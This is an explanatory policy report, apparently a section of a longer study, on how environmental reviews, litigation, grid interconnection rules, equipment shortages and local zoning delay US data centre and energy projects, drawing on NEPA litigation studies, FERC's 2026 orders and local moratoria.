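The most quoted study of lawsuits is *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, published in 2024 by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank. The institute's analysts worked with the law firm Holland & Knight to classify 387 NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 per cent of the cases overall and 71 per cent of those about energy. The analysts say that lawsuits still delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average, and conclude that NEPA litigation mainly delays projects.

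Across all the cases, an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of the review and the end of the appeal, and the energy figure seems to rest on a similar count. But developers can often build while a case is running, so a project can spend years in litigation without opening any later. In a separate sample from Resources for the Future, four of the 12 solar projects that opponents took to court after a full impact statement were generating electricity before the appeals court ruled.

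A lawsuit can also delay a project without a court order, if lenders won't finance construction until the case is over. The Institute for Progress argues that this uncertainty raises the cost of capital and discourages developers from proposing marginal projects. Neither effect would appear in a count of court cases.

Appeals also take longer than other cases, and the 2024 study missed the many disputes that end in a district court or in a settlement. The Breakthrough Institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, covers more than 1,400 cases in district and appeals courts. The median project spent one year and seven months in court. For energy projects, a median of three years passed between the agency's final approval and the last ruling. About 7 per cent of all projects stayed in litigation for more than six years.

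The environmental law scholar Eric Biber considers the larger sample an improvement but still incomplete. In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), he points out that many cases never produce a ruling in the legal database that the institute searched. If those cases tend to end early, the study overstates how long litigation takes.

Biber also objects to treating the agencies' high success rate as evidence that most lawsuits are frivolous. In the follow-up study, only 26 per cent of rulings found a legal flaw and ordered a remedy. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, reports that agencies won 78 per cent of substantive NEPA cases in the appeals courts. But these figures cover only disputes that reached a ruling. If agencies settle the cases they expect to lose, judges see a weaker set of complaints. The threat of a lawsuit may also have improved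 projects that nobody challenged.

### A 15-month gap that disappeared

In *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, Fraas, Joiner and colleagues (2025) at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, looked for lawsuits against wind, solar and geothermal projects that had completed NEPA reviews. Among projects with a full impact statement, opponents had challenged 12 of 32 solar, 8 of 16 wind and 1 of 3 geothermal projects. District courts typically took about a year to decide a case, and an appeal added at least two more years.

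The first version of the study, published in July 2025, reported that challenged wind and solar projects took about 15 months longer to start operating. REGlobal's *Barriers to Building Energy Infrastructure in US* repeats that finding, but the institute corrected the study in October. In the corrected version, challenged projects took an average of 41.2 months from the record of decision to operation, compared with 40.9 months for unchallenged ones.

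These averages are nearly equal because large differences cancel out. Challenged wind projects took about 16 months longer than unchallenged ones, while challenged solar projects were about 15 months quicker. Fraas and colleagues say their sample is too small for a meaningful statistical analysis. The corrected study no longer supports the claim that lawsuits add more than a year, but it doesn't show that they are harmless either.

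The averages also leave out projects that never opened. Lawsuits caused or contributed to the end of three projects, and six more had significant delays. Casa Diablo IV, a geothermal plant in California, had one of the longest delays, about seven years, after a labour organisation challenged the air emission limits in a state permit. BAAJA's rules on NEPA lawsuits would not have prevented that case, because it concerned a state agency's decision under state law.

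In the study, opponents filed 22 of 27 federal cases within 120 days of the agency's decision, and nearly all within 180. Most of the cases would have met BAAJA's 150-day filing limit, as Bookbinder expected.

### Why the comparison is difficult

Opponents are more likely to sue over a large project on sensitive land than a small one beside an existing substation. The large project may also take longer to finance, connect and build, even without a lawsuit. A gap in completion times between challenged and unchallenged projects therefore partly reflects differences that existed before anyone sued, which researchers call a selection problem.

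An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 20 easy sites take 30 months each to build and 20 difficult ones take 50. Opponents sue over two easy sites and ten difficult ones, and the lawsuits cause no delay.

| | Easy sites (30 months) | Difficult sites (50 months) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 2 | 10 | 47 months |
| Unchallenged | 18 | 10 | 37 months |

The challenged projects take ten months longer on average, even though no lawsuit had any effect. Attributing this gap to litigation would therefore overstate the delay from lawsuits by ten months.

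Selection can also hide a real delay. Opponents have little reason to sue over a project that is about to fail for lack of money, so the projects they challenge may be the ones with the best prospects. Something like this could explain the solar result. In 2010 the Obama administration fast-tracked a group of renewable projects, and opponents sued over ten of the solar ones. The developers of those ten had to start construction by 30 September 2011 to qualify for federal loan guarantees, so they had a strong reason to hurry whether or not anyone sued. They might have finished even sooner without the lawsuits.

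Estimates of how common lawsuits are depend heavily on which reviews researchers count. Fraas and colleagues cite two studies that found about one lawsuit for every 450 NEPA reviews, most of which were categorical exclusions. They also cite Bennon and Wilson, who found that 64 per cent of large solar projects with a full impact statement faced lawsuits. Reformers have large energy projects like these in mind.

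Biber proposes that researchers follow every project proposed in a category, such as transmission lines, through approval and any litigation. This would give a proper rate of lawsuits and allow comparisons between similar projects. It would still miss projects that developers never proposed because they feared the process.

### The case that reviews are not the main obstacle

Several environmental groups argue that Congress has been working on the wrong problem. The Environmental Law Institute's *An “Abundance” of Questions* (2026) begins by noting that full reviews are rare. Impact statements make up about 1 per cent of NEPA documents. Only 5 per cent of wind and solar projects between 2010 and 2021 needed one, and opponents challenged 1.5 per cent of renewable projects in court. In a survey, wind and solar developers named environmental regulation as the cause of delay for fewer than 15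 per cent of projects.

Where reviews are slow, the institute mostly blames the agencies' lack of resources. Tight budgets leave them short of staff and expertise, their technology is out of date, and their offices apply the same policy differently. Federal agencies also coordinate poorly with each other and with the states. Outside the federal process, local opposition and the queue for grid connections hold up more projects. The Center for Progressive Reform likewise concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over the life of a project.

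The institute adds that public participation can save time. For the Ten West Link, a transmission line between Arizona and California, people objected to a route that threatened sacred Indigenous lands and a wildlife refuge. The developers chose another route that used existing infrastructure, which reduced cost and construction time.

Data on what happens after approval support much of this argument. *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, a summary of the Resources for the Future research published in Resources, reports that 11 of 24 solar projects and six of 14 wind projects took more than four years after the record of decision to start operating. NEPA review was no longer delaying them, although some were in court. The summary mentions developers' financial problems and grid connections as likely causes. Shortening the review by a year might have had little effect on these projects,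 which then spent more than four years waiting for other things.

The 5 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Most wind and solar farms avoid NEPA by using private land, and if some developers choose private land to avoid the review, the low number partly reflects the burden of NEPA. The figure also counts a small solar farm the same as a very large one. Resources for the Future found that 10 per cent of the solar capacity and 3.7 per cent of the wind capacity installed over its study period went through NEPA.

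The argument about staffing explains why reviews are slow and suggests a different remedy. If a review waits months for one of an agency's few biologists, hiring another may help more than setting a deadline. Some of the biologist's work may itself be a response to the threat of a lawsuit. ACORE's *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, from a renewable energy trade group, says agencies lengthen reviews to make them "litigation-proof". If so, the threat of lawsuits delays even projects that nobody challenges, and BAAJA's limits on what courts can do may save more time than its deadlines.

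### Did the 2023 deadlines work?

The median time for an impact statement fell from 2.5 years in 2023, when the statutory deadlines took effect, to 2.2 in 2024, but the deadlines may not have caused the fall. The largest drop came between 2019 and 2021, before the deadlines became law, and the share of statements that met the two-year limit was 41 per cent in both 2022 and 2024.

Comparing review times before and after 2023 could also understate the effect of deadlines, because regulations had already set the same one-year and two-year limits in 2020, according to JD Supra. Those limits could have caused some of the fall in review times before 2023. The pandemic, changes of administration and a different mix of projects could also have affected review times in those years.

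The Council on Environmental Quality said in January 2025 that it was too early to judge. Many of the environmental impact statements that agencies finished in 2024 had begun before the law changed. The council suggested grouping reviews by the year they started and using survival analysis, a statistical method that can account for reviews still unfinished. Otherwise, the first results after a reform cover only the quickest reviews, because the slower ones have not ended yet.

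Agencies must also tell Congress each year which deadlines they missed and why. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* (2025) collects the first of these reports, which cover June 2023 to June 2025. Even an impact statement begun on the day the law took effect was not due until the end of that period, so the reports came too early to properly test the two-year limit.

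Even a clear fall in review times would not prove that projects were opening sooner. Reviews are timed from the notice of intent, and an agency can delay that notice until the developer has finished more of the studies. This shortens the official review but not the developer's total wait. The time before the notice can be long. Among 16 solar projects for which Resources for the Future knew the date of the first application or similar step, none was operating within five years of that date, although the formal review of a solar project took 27 months on average.

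One of the few detailed statistical tests of official time targets concerns wetlands. Developers who fill a wetland often pay to restore another through a mitigation bank, which the Army Corps of Engineers must approve. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *The Time it Takes for Restoration* (2026) examined approval times before and after the Corps adopted a performance target in 2020 and issued memos on timeliness in 2023 and 2024. National approval times stayed fairly steady, though some categories changed after 2020. The median federal processing time was 12 days shorter than in the centre's previous report, while the time taken by the banks' sponsors grew by 11 days a year. The results suggest that a target can slightly shorten an agency's part of the work without shortening the whole process.

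In July 2025, Congress let developers pay for faster reviews. According to Power Magazine's *Permitting the AI Boom*, a developer who pays 125 per cent of a review's expected cost is entitled to an environmental assessment within 180 days or an impact statement within a year. Unlike a deadline alone, this brings in money that could pay for more staff. Any impact statement begun in the scheme's first months would only recently have come due.

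### FAST-41 and the emergency procedures

The permitting council that runs FAST-41 says FAST-41 shortens a project's review by an average of 18 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Permitting Boss Aims to Deliver on AI Data Center Plans*. No independent study appears to have confirmed the council's estimate.

The available averages suggest a smaller effect. ACORE reports that FAST-41 projects took about four years to complete an impact statement as of June 2024, compared with an average of 4.5 years for all projects between 2010 and 2018. But the average for all federal impact statements fell to 3.8 years between 2021 and 2024, so FAST-41 projects were no faster than average.

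Selection also biases this comparison, this time against the programme. FAST-41 takes on large projects that need permits from several agencies, and these might have taken five or six years without help. About a third of its current projects had still exceeded 4.5 years, and half of those were transmission lines. A fair test would compare those lines with similar ones outside the programme.

After Trump declared a national energy emergency in 2025, agencies set much shorter limits of 14 days for an environmental assessment and 28 days for an impact statement on certain energy projects, excluding wind and solar, according to Resources. The median impact statement in 2024 took about 26 months. An agency could not do the same work in 28 days, so it must study less or rely on studies the developer finished beforehand. No study has yet established whether projects approved this way start operating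 sooner.

The unequal treatment has led to litigation. *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI*, published by Georgetown Law, describes a lawsuit in which RENEW Northeast accuses the Interior Department of arbitrarily disfavouring wind and solar projects.

Past experience suggests that very fast reviews attract lawsuits. In the Resources for the Future sample, every lawsuit over a Bureau of Land Management review concerned a project that was a candidate for the Obama administration's fast track. Plaintiffs said the hurry had led to inadequate studies and poor consultation with tribes. Fraas and colleagues found no new lawsuits against the bureau's reviews after January 2014. The fast track may not be the only reason for this pattern, since developers may also have learned to avoid sensitive sites, and opponents had mostly been losing. The R Street Institute (2021) found a similar pattern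 across agencies. The Forest Service, which writes its reviews quickly, was 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit as other agencies, though forest projects attract many lawsuits for other reasons.

This trade-off may now be weaker. In 2010, opponents could hope that a court would cancel a permit over a hurried review, but under BAAJA a court can't do that. Opponents may now sue less often, or sue under other laws. All the studies of litigation cover cases under the old rules, so they are a poor guide to how much time the new rules will save.

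### What this means for data centres

None of these studies measures how approvals affect data centres. Most of the detailed studies cover wind and solar farms, while the federal reviews that matter most for AI sites concern gas pipelines, transmission lines and federal land. For a site on private land that uses existing grid power, a study of county zoning decisions would be more useful than any study of NEPA.

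A federal review could hold up a data centre if it takes longer than construction. The median impact statement in 2024 took 26 months, while Anthropic expected a frontier site to take 18 to 24 months to build. If a developer starts building while FERC is still studying the pipeline for its turbines, the halls could be ready before the pipeline company has permission to dig. A faster review would then let the site open sooner, provided the turbines had arrived. If the pipeline needs only an environmental assessment, which takes about ten months, the review will probably end long before the power plant is finished, and shortening it would save little or no time.

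## Why does electricity take so long, and can regulators shorten the wait?

Building lines and substations is often the slowest step in connecting a data centre or other large load to the grid, according to *Speed to Power*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report (Kahrl and Frick, 2026). Regulators have so far concentrated on an earlier step, the engineering studies. Their reforms could save some data centres a year, but many would still wait several more years for equipment and construction.

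### From request to power

A developer that wants to connect to the grid usually starts with the local utility. Together they send a request to the transmission line owner, which leads the process, according to RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*. In much of the country a regional grid operator also takes part. It runs the transmission system and the wholesale power market, while utilities and other companies own the lines. The largest grid operator is PJM, whose territory covers 13 states and includes the data centre cluster in northern Virginia.

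Connecting even a small site can involve several organisations. Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 10 MW customer in the Midwest that connects to low-voltage local wires. The local utility and the transmission owner may be different companies, and both would probably have to study the request. The transmission owner would then coordinate its results with the grid operator.

A system impact study simulates the grid with the new load added to check for overloaded lines or unstable voltages. A facilities study then estimates the equipment needed, its cost and the construction schedule. National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections* describes the list of upgrades as non-binding and allows for costs up to 30 per cent above the estimate or 15 per cent below it.

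Most large customers receive firm service, which means the utility plans to meet their full demand in every hour of the year. Engineers therefore study whether the grid could serve the site at its maximum demand under the worst conditions, even if those occur only a few hours a year. Kyle Thomas, an engineer at the consultancy Elevate Energy, estimates that this study takes 3 to 12 months for utilities that own both power plants and wires outside the grid operators' regions, and can take 6 to 24 months inside those regions.

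Regulators approve the rules on who pays for the upgrades, and BAAJA moves more of the transmission bill to data centres. These rules can also affect speed, because without clear ones a utility may have to argue the matter before a regulator for each new project. The Energy Systems Integration Group, a non-profit association of grid engineers, calls some of the requests speculative and warns that utilities may build for data centres that never open, leaving other customers with underused equipment (ESIG 2026).

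After the developer signs a contract, the utility orders equipment and builds the substation and lines. Engineers then test the connection and turn on the power, sometimes in stages. *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, warns developers that they may not get their full load on the date they requested.

American Transmission Company, which owns lines in the upper Midwest, expects studies to take 6 to 18 months, and construction to take 18 to 60 months if the site needs a line extension (cited in Kahrl and Frick). The table adds the two ranges and shows how the total would change if the studies took half as long.

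| Months | Quickest case | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 6 | 18 |
| Construction with a line extension | 18 | 60 |
| Total | 24 | 78 |
| Total with the study in half the time | 21 | 69 |

Halving the study time would save three to nine months, or about an eighth of the total wait. A site beside a substation with spare capacity would save a larger share because it needs little construction. Faster permits could also help if the new line needs approvals, but the company's ranges do not show how much of the 18 to 60 months is spent on permits.

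### Power plants and data centres do not share a queue

Most statistics about "the interconnection queue" cover requests to connect power plants and batteries that would supply the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks these requests in regions with about 98 per cent of US generating capacity. Its July 2026 report found 2,061 GW of plants and storage in the queue, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. That was 10 per cent less than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023.

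Most of this capacity will never be built. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 per cent of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and 13 per cent was operating. They withdraw more than 40 per cent of capacity even after signing a connection agreement for it. Grid problems are only one reason, because a plant also needs land, permits, finance, equipment and a buyer for its power.

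In 2025 the median time from a power plant's connection request to its connection agreement was well over three years, and the median time from request to commercial operation was more than five. The second figure covers only the minority of projects that reached operation, and only in regions with data.

In 2023 FERC adopted major reforms to the process for connecting generators to the grid, which took effect in most regions in 2024. The backlog has since shrunk, and several grid operators signed agreements for record amounts of capacity in 2025. But the laboratory considers it too early to understand the reforms' effects, and says market conditions may also have contributed to the withdrawal of more than 750 GW in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that the queue shrank by another 3.5 per cent in the first half of 2026, to 1,919 GW, and that timelines had begun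 to improve. A shorter queue does not necessarily mean more electricity, because projects that withdraw shorten it without producing any power.

Records of data centre requests are much poorer. When Kahrl and Frick wrote their report, only three grid operators had a formal process for large loads, and each defined them differently. ERCOT's process starts at 75 MW. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, starts at 50 MW for high-voltage connections, and New York's operator starts at just over 10 MW. A total of their requests would therefore include a 20 MW data centre in New York but not one in Texas.

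PJM has no queue for loads. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains that PJM relies on utilities to report the large customers they expect, and 12 utilities presented their figures in September 2026. For projects expected in the next few years, PJM looks for firm commitments, such as a contract to build the connection, and it treats later projects as less certain.

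Developers can also ask several utilities for power for the same project and build wherever they get it first. Texas now requires customers of 75 MW or more to disclose similar requests that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw their current one. PJM's utilities must ask their customers about duplicate requests. Kahrl and Frick note that it is often difficult to tell whether two requests are for the same project.

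Estimates of how much new generating capacity data centres need can change greatly. PJM had planned to arrange 6,800 MW as a backstop for data centre demand, but after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said it might need as little as 630 MW (Howland (2026), *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The Department of Energy has asked for continuous tracking of whether large projects are opened, scaled down, delayed or cancelled, so that regulators can assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible (Howland (2026), *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). This tracking would also show how long data centres wait for power, which nobody can currently measure nationally.

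Press accounts often blur these distinctions. webhosting.today's *FERC orders six grid operators to fix the data center queue* (2026) implies a single queue, but PJM, the largest of the six, doesn't have one for data centres. Readers can also easily confuse the time a study takes with the time a connection takes. In the headline of a November announcement, PJM said its new plan would cut "interconnection process time" in half, but the text below refers to studies. Miller (2026) reported the same news on an Illinois politics site under a more accurate headline, *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half*.

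The generator queue still affects data centres that need a new plant to supply them. Kahrl and Frick say it may be the main bottleneck for large loads in some places. Where it is, a faster study of the data centre would do little to shorten the wait.

### FERC's orders of June 2026

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, while states decide which power plants to allow and what retail customers pay. A data centre usually buys its electricity at retail but draws it through the transmission system, so FERC and the state each have some authority over the data centre. As of June 2026, FERC had standard rules for connecting power plants to the transmission system but not for connecting electricity users such as data centres.

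The Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider such rules in October 2025, and the proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments. On 18 June 2026 FERC responded with separate orders to the six grid operators it regulates: PJM, SPP and the operators for the Midwest, California, New England and New York. FERC's summary says each operator had 60 days to show that its existing rules were fair even though they lacked clear provisions for large loads, or to propose new ones.

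FERC suggested that the operators make their studies more efficient and the costs of upgrades clearer. It also wanted new services for customers that can reduce their demand, rules for data centres next to power plants, and a way to study plants together with the large loads they will serve. The operators had 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation.

The orders did not themselves speed up any connection. They changed no tariff, the document that sets a grid operator's rules and charges, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. But FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

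The orders also leave out much of the Southeast and the West. The law firm White & Case notes that they apply only to regions with a grid operator, although FERC kept the wider proceeding open for possible action elsewhere. The orders don't cover most of Texas either, because ERCOT, the grid operator there, is outside FERC's authority on these matters.

SPP had already gone further. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) reports that FERC approved SPP's faster processes for large loads and their accompanying generation in January 2026. FERC approved a conditional service for large loads in June. These are probably the best sources of early evidence, because developers can already use them.

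### PJM's rejected plan and its new proposal

Data centres in PJM's region are adding demand faster than companies are adding power plants and lines. To limit how much power new data centres can take when supplies are short, PJM proposed to curtail large loads that did not have matching new generation. It also proposed an interim service and "bring your own new capacity" rules for customers. FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October 2026, saying that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

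FERC had also declined in March to rule that PJM may refuse large loads it cannot serve reliably. PJM's independent market monitor had asked for that ruling, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). The two decisions make it harder for PJM to limit demand, so adding supply quickly matters more.

Grid operators filed their main responses to the June orders on 16 November, well after the original 60-day deadline. PJM proposed a process called Fast Energization, which would study power plants and large loads together and take one year instead of two. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) says developers would get early results from a quick screening. They would then have to show, earlier than they do now, that they had the money and were ready to build, which should remove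 speculative projects. States would also see which transmission costs came from data centres.

Studying power plants and loads together could avoid unnecessary grid upgrades. In an example from Kahrl and Frick, a 20 MW customer installs 5 MW of solar panels and 5 MW of batteries. One organisation may study the full 20 MW of demand while another studies the full 10 MW of supply, with neither accounting for the other. Both may then call for upgrades that the combined site doesn't need.

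A joint process could become harder to manage. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large buyers of electricity, argues that PJM's "mega queue" would slow both new plants and customer connections (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). Withdrawals could cause such delays, because if a large plant drops out of a joint study, engineers may have to recalculate the results for the data centres that depended on it.

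Even if the plan works, it shortens only part of the wait. If construction at a PJM site took as long as it does at American Transmission Company, cutting the study from 24 months to 12 would reduce the total wait from 42–84 months to 30–72. Saving a year is valuable to the developer, but it shortens the total wait by 14 to 29 per cent, less than the "half" in PJM's headline. PJM acknowledges this limit by describing study time as the factor its planners can influence.

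PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. The other operators' filings focus on flexible demand, rules for customers that supply their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
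| SPP's faster processes for large loads and their generation | Approved in January 2026 | Data centres in SPP |
| SPP's conditional service for large loads | Approved in June 2026 | Data centres in SPP |
| PJM's fast track for up to ten large power plants a year | Approved, with the last rules effective from 31 July 2026 | PJM customers, once the plants open |
| PJM's new transmission services for data centres beside power plants | FERC has set terms but ordered further changes to PJM's filing | Data centres that share a site with generation |
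| FERC's orders of 18 June | Issued, but changed no tariff | Nobody directly |
| PJM's plan to curtail loads without new generation | Mostly rejected on 9 October 2026 | Nobody |
| PJM's joint one-year study | Proposed on 16 November 2026 | Plants and large loads in PJM |
| Other operators' November filings | Proposed | Large loads in their regions |

FERC has approved a fast track for connecting power plants to PJM's grid. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026) says the track is for large projects that can bring significant capacity online quickly. But a plant that enters it still needs permits, turbines and builders before it can supply a data centre.

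### Using less power at peak times

Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so for most of the year they have capacity to spare. A data centre that agrees to reduce its demand when the grid is most strained could use some of this spare capacity without waiting for new power plants or lines. It might pause AI training, move work to another region, or switch to batteries or generators.

The best-known estimate of how much flexible load the US grid could add comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University. They compared hourly demand with past peaks in 22 regions that make up most of the grid, and found room for about 76 GW of new load if that load could cut its annual electricity use by 0.25 per cent. The figure rose to 98 GW at 0.5 per cent and 126 GW at 1 per cent. For a data centre that otherwise runs at constant power, a 0.25 per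 cent cut equals a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year, or half power for about 44 hours.

Those figures are an upper limit for planning purposes, because the researchers checked whether regions had enough generation but did not model bottlenecks on individual lines. A region may have 5 GW to spare while the substation nearest the data centre has none. The developer would still need a physical connection, and perhaps a new line.

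Duke's Nicholas Institute says that when utilities study a large customer's connection, they typically assume it will use its maximum power even when the grid is under most strain, whether or not it can cut back. The institute recommends that utilities take into account a customer's binding promise to reduce demand when the grid operator signals, which could greatly reduce the upgrades that a study calls for. This could save more time than a faster study, because the customer would not have to wait for the avoided upgrades to be built.

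Power plants already have a similar choice. They can accept a connection that the grid operator may restrict, in return for lower costs and sometimes an earlier start. These restrictions may be permanent or last only until new lines are ready. Electricity users have historically had no such option. SPP's conditional service and PJM's planned interim service are early attempts to create one.

Interruptible service suits data centres that train models better than those that answer users' requests. Training can pause and resume from a saved copy of the model, although expensive chips sit idle in the meantime. A site that answers requests can't stop unless another site has room for its work. Diesel generators could supply power during interruptions, but the site might lose its less strict air permit if it runs them more often.

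The grid operator also has to control when the cuts happen. On 22 July 2026, after a routine transmission disturbance, data centres in PJM using nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators without warning. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) calls it the largest such event in PJM's history, with effects on voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. Many data centres can therefore leave the grid quickly, but they can destabilise it if they all leave at once. In November PJM asked FERC to require data centres to stay connected through such disturbances.

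### Generating power on site

A site that supplies all its own electricity, usually from gas turbines, avoids the connection process, but it needs spare turbines or batteries in case a generator fails. Many developers therefore also want a grid connection, if only for backup or later expansion.

New rules in PJM could shorten the wait for large data centres beside power plants. Under the old rules, such a site probably had to wait for every grid upgrade needed to serve its full demand. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that an interim service would let the site draw interruptible power while the upgrades continue. A site that makes most of its own electricity could also contract for a smaller amount from the grid and might avoid some upgrades. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*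 (2026) says FERC set terms for these services in June but sent parts of PJM's filing back.

On-site power will also save developers less in grid charges than it used to. PJM previously let utilities subtract any amount of on-site generation from a customer's demand when calculating transmission charges. According to the National Law Review, FERC has accepted a 50 MW threshold for this practice, not counting backup generators. A large AI site would exceed that threshold many times over.

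Generating power on site with gas makes air permits much more important, because turbines that run all day may need a full New Source Review permit before construction. Faster permitting could then bring computing capacity sooner, if the turbines and the building were otherwise ready.

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, didn't wait for the local grid to supply enough power for its first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It brought in gas turbines, which led to a dispute over air permits. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents, counted 35 turbines on the site, none with an air permit. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. The law center said the Clean Air Act allowed no such exemption for turbines of this size. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department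 issued a permit for 15 turbines, and opponents appealed.

The permit did not delay that data centre, because the turbines were already running. If officials had required the permit first, xAI would have had to find other power or start later, so the case supports the claim that air permits can delay on-site gas power. It also shows why the permits exist, since people living nearby breathed the exhaust while the legal argument continued. A similar dispute followed over xAI's turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

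Developers also have to obtain the turbines. GE Vernova, one of the few makers of the largest models, said in December 2025 that its orders and reservations stretched into 2029. Smaller turbines and engines generally burn more fuel per unit of electricity, but they can arrive sooner, which helps explain why developers install dozens of them. A quicker air permit may help a developer that has already reserved a turbine, but a developer placing a new order will probably have its permit long before the turbine arrives.

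### Transformers and switchgear

Grid connections and on-site plants both need transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which controls circuits and shuts them off when there is a fault. Circuit breakers are the central part of high-voltage switchgear. Anthropic found in mid-2025 that US-made transformers and breakers had a lead time of roughly three years, which is longer than the longest study in Thomas's ranges. If a utility orders them only after the study and the contract, a one-year study followed by a three-year delivery takes four years, not counting installation and testing.

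Permits can't shorten the time it takes to manufacture equipment, but regulators can affect when manufacturing begins. Kahrl and Frick suggest letting utilities buy equipment before they have a specific need for it. If a utility orders a standard transformer during the study, the study and the delivery overlap, and the wait in the same example falls from four years to three. Another option is to let the customer build some of the grid facilities itself, since a large technology company may already have suitable transformers on order.

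If a utility buys equipment early and the data centre never opens, somebody has to pay for it. After a fall in forecasts like the one in PJM, the utility could be left with equipment that no customer needs for years. Buying standard sizes reduces the risk because the utility can use the equipment elsewhere, and deposits from developers can cover some of the rest. Better records of which projects are real would therefore help speed up construction as well as studies. Kahrl and Frick found no broader effort to work out how to shorten construction times, although these are often the largest part of the wait.

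## How do states and towns use approvals to stop or condition AI building?

A developer that has ordered transformers and has a place in the grid study still needs permission to build on its land, usually from state and local officials. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that BAAJA limits some state powers over water quality and transmission lines, but that governors, legislatures and counties keep many other powers.

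### The powers that remain

Zoning is the strongest local power. A county board can refuse to rezone one site, or it can rewrite the zoning code so that no data centre qualifies anywhere. It can also adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving new projects, while it decides what the code should say.

States control most air and water permits. These matter more when a site burns gas all day, as the dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis showed. State regulators also decide whether a utility may build new power plants. Opponents of Meta's site in Louisiana are challenging the gas plants that would supply it. Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club attorney involved in the case, told Liu and colleagues that the challenge relies heavily on state laws. In the summer of 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of projects.

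Tax terms rarely stop a data centre, but they affect where developers want to build. Many states exempt servers from sales tax, and counties often reduce property tax. Legislators have become less generous. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 32 per cent of the 2025 data centre bills it reviewed would have introduced or increased incentives, compared with 11 per cent of those from 2026.

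Local officials can also reopen a deal. In December 2023, King George County in Virginia approved a $6 billion Amazon project with a tax abatement. In early 2024, a newly elected board voted to renegotiate the agreement, and in April it voted to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land. The case appears in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers events up to March 2025. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm that sells its detailed reports.

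### How one town blocked a project

Diode Ventures proposed a $1.5 billion data centre, the Harper Road Technology Park, in the small town of Peculiar, Missouri. Residents formed a group called "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar" and objected to the noise, the look of the buildings and the likely effect on their home values. Opposition grew in June 2024, and in August the town's Board of Aldermen sent the proposal back to its planning committee.

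On 3 October the planning commission announced an ordinance that removed data centres from the zoning code, starting on 17 October. Diode then had no category to apply under, and Data Center Watch lists the project as blocked. The ban came about four months after the first strong opposition.

The town changed the permitted uses of the land, so it didn't have to show that the data centre would break a noise or pollution standard. None of the federal reforms would have helped Diode.

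### Moratoria

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction. Some of these places had no project to pause. The table combines New York's order with examples from Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | One year | Google had proposed a $2 billion site in a neighbouring town across the state line |
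| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18 months | Time to write land-use and environmental rules |
| New York State | 14 July | About a year, with no fixed end | Statewide environmental study |
| Harpersville, Alabama | 3 August | Six months | Developers had approached neighbouring communities |
| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | Through 2031 | Limited local water supply |

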